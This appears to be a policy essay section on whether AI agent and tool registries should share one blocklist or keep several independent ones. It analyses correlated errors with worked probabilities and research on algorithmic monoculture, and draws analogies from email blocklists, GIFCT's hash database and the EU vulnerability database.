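Raskar and colleagues propose joining a central index of AI agents to local registries, an arrangement they call a "quilt". The index would list some agents directly, and for others would only point to the registry of the company or government responsible. They concede that the index would have poorer information about the agents that companies control most tightly.

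### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose five companies each use a list that blocks 1% of good tools. If the lists' errors are independent, the chance that all five companies block a given good tool is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If the companies share one list with the same error rate, the chance is one in a hundred.

Shared and separate lists produce the same expected number of wrong refusals. Out of 10,000 good tools, each of the five companies refuses 100, which makes 500 refusals in total. With separate lists, those refusals fall on about 490 tools, nearly all of which are refused by only one company. With a shared list, all five companies refuse the same 100 tools.

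If each list misses 5% of bad tools, then with five independent lists the chance that at least one company lets a given bad tool in is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With one shared list, only 5% of bad tools get in, but they get in at all five companies. The expected number of admissions is again the same.

| Outcome | Five independent lists | One shared list | Majority vote of five lists |
|---|---|---|---|
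| At least one company refuses a good tool | 4.9% | 1% | 0.001% |
| All five refuse a good tool | One in ten billion | 1% | 0.001% |
| At least one company admits a bad tool | 23% | 5% | 0.12% |
| All five admit a bad tool | One in 3.2 million | 5% | 0.12% |

In the last column, the five maintainers still work separately, but every company enforces the majority's verdict. This costs as much as running five lists but produces far fewer mistakes than any single list. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, found something similar when they simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates. Firms hired slightly better people when they shared a ranking that averaged their separate estimates than when they used separate rankings, and both methods did better than a single shared estimate. Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether firms could pool their estimates this way in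 practice.

Local lists can limit the effect of a central list's mistakes if companies may overrule it. If each of the five companies independently finds and reverses half of the wrong bans, about one good tool in 3,200 remains blocked at all five. If the companies may only add bans, the figure is at least one in a hundred.

Whether scattered or shared failures are worse depends on how the harm adds up. If an attacker can use one company to break into its business partners, admitting a harmful tool at a single company may cause most of the damage, which favours a shared list. If five hospitals could cover for each other, the worst case is a tool that disables all of them at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did to computers around the world, which favours separate lists. Similarly, a developer that could easily absorb the loss of one customer in five may go out of business if it loses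 all five.

### Why real lists are not independent

The figure of one in ten billion is correct only if maintainers never rely on each other, but they often do. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) describes how the firewall project FireHOL builds its blocklists by combining other people's, including some from Spamhaus, a well-known maintainer of email blocklists. According to *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022), another list, SURBL, also includes entries from outside blacklists. An operator that uses both a list and its source may count one maintainer's judgment as two.

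Even a little copying between lists makes it much more likely that all of them block the same good tool. If half of each list's wrong bans come from a common source, all five lists block about one good tool in 200, which is 50 million times as many as if the lists were independent. If only 1% of the wrong bans come from that source, all five still block about one in 10,000.

Lists can also share mistakes without copying. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure of this for people whom every decision-maker rejects. It divides the observed share of such people by the share expected if the decisions were independent, so a result of 1 means no excess. In the paper's experiments, models trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples. Building on the same foundation model (a large general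 model that developers adapt) had mixed effects, and in tests on photographs it made shared failures less common.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to commercial systems in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. On one set of spoken commands, three companies' systems failed on 1.9%, 2.5% and 8.1% of the recordings. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed together on about 0.004%. They failed together on 1%, about 260 times as many.

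Registries that use language models to scan tools should expect the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 350 models and reports that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The errors of more accurate models were more correlated, so if maintainers all switch to the best available scanner, they may make fewer mistakes but have more of them in common.

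Some of this agreement may only mean that certain cases are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found that much of the excess agreement among language models disappeared, or even reversed, after adjusting for question difficulty. But this method can also hide shared errors. When the analysis included only OpenAI's models, their agreement seemed to come from hard questions, and the correlation appeared only after other companies' models were added.

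When every list blocks a developer, the remedy depends on the cause, though the effect on the developer is the same. If the lists' maintainers copy each other, separating the lists would help, but if they all misjudge the same hard case, such as a harmless skill that has to send a password, the maintainers of another list will probably misjudge it too.

Some security lists, by contrast, hardly agree. *Dismantling Common Internet Services for Ad-Malware Detection* (2024) checked about 1.2 million web domains against filters run by Cisco, Quad9 and Cloudflare. Roughly 5,700 of the domains (0.47%) were blocked by at least one filter, but only seven were blocked by all three. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) reports no overlap between the results of two popular blocklists in a week of real traffic.

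This result does not fit the independence assumed in the table. If each filter independently caught 95% of the same bad domains, all three would have caught about 86% of them. The filters must be missing many bad domains, blocking many harmless sites or using different definitions of "malicious". Lists that differ this much would rarely all block a good tool, but a company that relied on one of them would be poorly protected.

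### Research on shared algorithms

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a slightly better algorithm available to both. The algorithm is the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does.

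But if both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second has to take the algorithm's second-ranked candidate. With its own evaluator, that firm would have had an independent assessment of everyone still available. In one example with three candidates, the two people hired are worth about 4% less in total than if both firms had used their own evaluators.

Kleinberg and Raghavan note that the effect disappears under one standard model of ranking, and the loss is about 0.2% in their three-firm example. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. The mechanism also applies poorly to tools. Only one firm can hire a given person, but any number of companies can use the same tool, so no company has to take a worse one because others chose first.

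Being rejected by every employer is a closer parallel. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied four million job applications that one vendor, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers. Applicants played short online games, and pymetrics reused their results for any further applications within 330 days. Most employers had their own models, but all the models used these game results.

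Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If the decisions had been independent, about 3% would have been rejected from all four, given the average rejection rate of 41.8%. Among those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected from all ten, though that is only about 21 people out of 522. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. However, the results of an earlier experiment with fake applications to 108 large American companies closely match what independent decisions would produce.

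The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were, so some may have been unsuited to every job they applied for. In the simulation, each of 939 sampled applicants would also have passed at least 52 of the vendor's 495 models, so one vendor with many models is much less restrictive than one list. AI registries that wrote their own criteria but all relied on the same scanner's report would resemble these employers.

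Hedden and Raghavan defend shared algorithms against the charge of exclusion. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job however the firms choose. They accept that this defence fails if each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, because separate algorithms then give a candidate more chances to pass. A registry usually works like that, with no fixed number of places, so wrongly blocking one tool does not free a place for another.

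They take more seriously the objection that a shared system explores too little. They simulated people who always choose whichever of two options has done better so far. People failed to identify the better option more often when everyone learned from a single shared record than when several groups kept separate records. A shared allowlist has this weakness, because if every company refuses an unlisted tool, nobody finds out whether it is any good.

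### Email blocklists

Email operators have used rival lists for decades. Spamhaus' *Blocklists* explains that a mail operator checks an incoming message against a list, then either rejects it or accepts it and tags it for more filtering. *SPAM* (2011) describes how separate groups run the lists, each with its own rules for adding and removing entries.

*Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) also sets out shared guidelines for the operators of these lists. Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012) highlights the advice to publish the criteria for listing and removal, answer removal requests quickly, and avoid lists that charge for removal. The guidelines are not binding, but a mail operator can stop using a list that doesn't meet them.

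Having several lists has helped during failures. *Novel Mechanism to Defend DDoS Attacks Caused by Spam* (2010) records that attackers flooded Spamhaus's servers with traffic in 2003 and put them out of service in 2006. Mail servers could turn to other lists in the meantime.

However, free choice has not kept the market evenly divided. Oracle's *Important updates regarding Spamhaus, an industry blocklist* warns email marketers that most internet providers use Spamhaus more often than any other blocklist, and that most receiving domains will block a sender it lists. The existence of other lists therefore does little to help someone whom Spamhaus lists by mistake.

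Users also neglect or misapply the lists they choose. Spamhaus complains that some providers use its lists to reject their own customers' outgoing mail, which is not what the lists are for. The freedom to leave a list also helps little if nobody checks which lists a server uses. A list called ORDB closed in 2006, but some operators never removed it from their settings. In March 2008 it began to report every address as listed, and those operators' servers rejected all incoming mail.

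### GIFCT's database of terrorist content

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed in December 2016 to share hashes of terrorist images and videos. The following year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which runs the database. Unlike the file hashes described earlier, these hashes still match a picture after small changes. When one member adds a hash, the others can search for copies, and each decides under its own rules whether to remove them.

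The benefit was clear after the attacks on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. People uploaded altered copies of the attacker's video faster than reviewers could deal with them, and the members shared hashes of more than 800 distinct versions. A small platform could not have found all of them by itself.

In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), the legal scholar evelyn douek argued that such arrangements let a few large companies set the limits of speech on many platforms with little outside scrutiny. Outsiders cannot inspect the database. A user can appeal to the platform that removed a video, but may never learn that the removal was based on another company's judgement. The same footage also has the same hash whether it is posted as propaganda or as evidence of a war crime.

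Members do not have to act on a match, so "cartel" is not a perfect description. But a small platform without reviewers will probably remove whatever matches, so formally separate decisions can have much the same effect as one central list. GIFCT has since become an independent organisation and publishes transparency reports, but member companies still fund it and sit on its governing board.

### The EU's vulnerability database

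The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, launched a European vulnerability database in May 2025, about four weeks after the CVE funding crisis. The timing was partly a coincidence, since a 2022 EU directive already required the database. It gives flaws its own numbers and links them to CVE numbers. It takes much of its content from CVE and also uses information from software makers and national response teams.

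If CVE shut down, Europe would still have an archive and a working system for numbering new flaws, though far fewer reports would reach it. Europe's database protects much less against wrong entries, because a false CVE record can be copied into it, as happens in other databases that copy CVE.

A second set of numbers also creates work for anyone who has to match it to the first. Some agent registries avoid this by computing an entry's identifier from its contents. Singh and colleagues describe AGNTCY's directory, in which registries that hold the same record have the same identifier for it without coordinating. Rival lists that used such identifiers would be easier to compare.

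### The case for each

The best argument for one list is that attackers can't look for a weaker one. If five independent lists each miss 5% of bad tools, nearly one bad tool in four gets past at least one of them. A single maintainer that learns of a theft can also warn everyone at once.

With one shared list instead of five, a developer has only one appeal to win. Reviews also cost less in total. At an assumed $50 per review, checking the MCP Registry's roughly 24,000 servers would cost $1.2 million if one maintainer did it and $6 million if five each did.

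The best argument for several lists is that every maintainer will eventually fail, through an outage, a bad update, lost funding or capture. When one does, users of the other lists are unaffected, and its own users can switch. Maintainers also have a reason to behave well, because their users might leave. Several lists also make mistakes easier to spot, because a tool that four maintainers approve and one blocks is an obvious one to recheck.

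### What evidence would help to decide

The two sides disagree about how harm spreads, how separate the lists would be in practice, whether users would leave a bad list, and whether one appeals desk would work well. AI registries do not appear to publish the figures that would settle these points, but most of those figures would not be hard to collect.

Incident reports could record which companies had allowed a malicious tool themselves and which were harmed because a partner had. If most victims had allowed the tool themselves, a gap in one list would mainly hurt that list's users, which would weaken the case for a single list. If the damage usually spread through partners, the 23% figure would be the main concern.

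Researchers could test how separate the lists are by submitting the same sample of known good and bad tools to each one. They could then compare the number of tools that every list got wrong with the number expected if the errors were independent. Yang and colleagues have already run six scanners on the same set of skills, so part of the data exists. A maintainer could also test for copying by adding an entry for a tool that doesn't exist and checking which other lists later include it, as mapmakers have done with fake streets.

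Experience with email suggests that most users stay with the dominant list. Gateway operators could test this by reporting how many companies switched lists or overruled the entry after a registry made a well-publicised mistake. If hardly any did, the freedom to leave would be a weak check on the maintainer, and the money would be better spent on a good appeals process for a central list.

For appeals, the useful measure is the time from a developer's first complaint until the last gateway stops blocking its tool. A central list should be faster, since only one decision has to change. But if its maintainer took three months to answer and four out of five rival lists took a week, the developer would get most of its customers back sooner with the rival lists.
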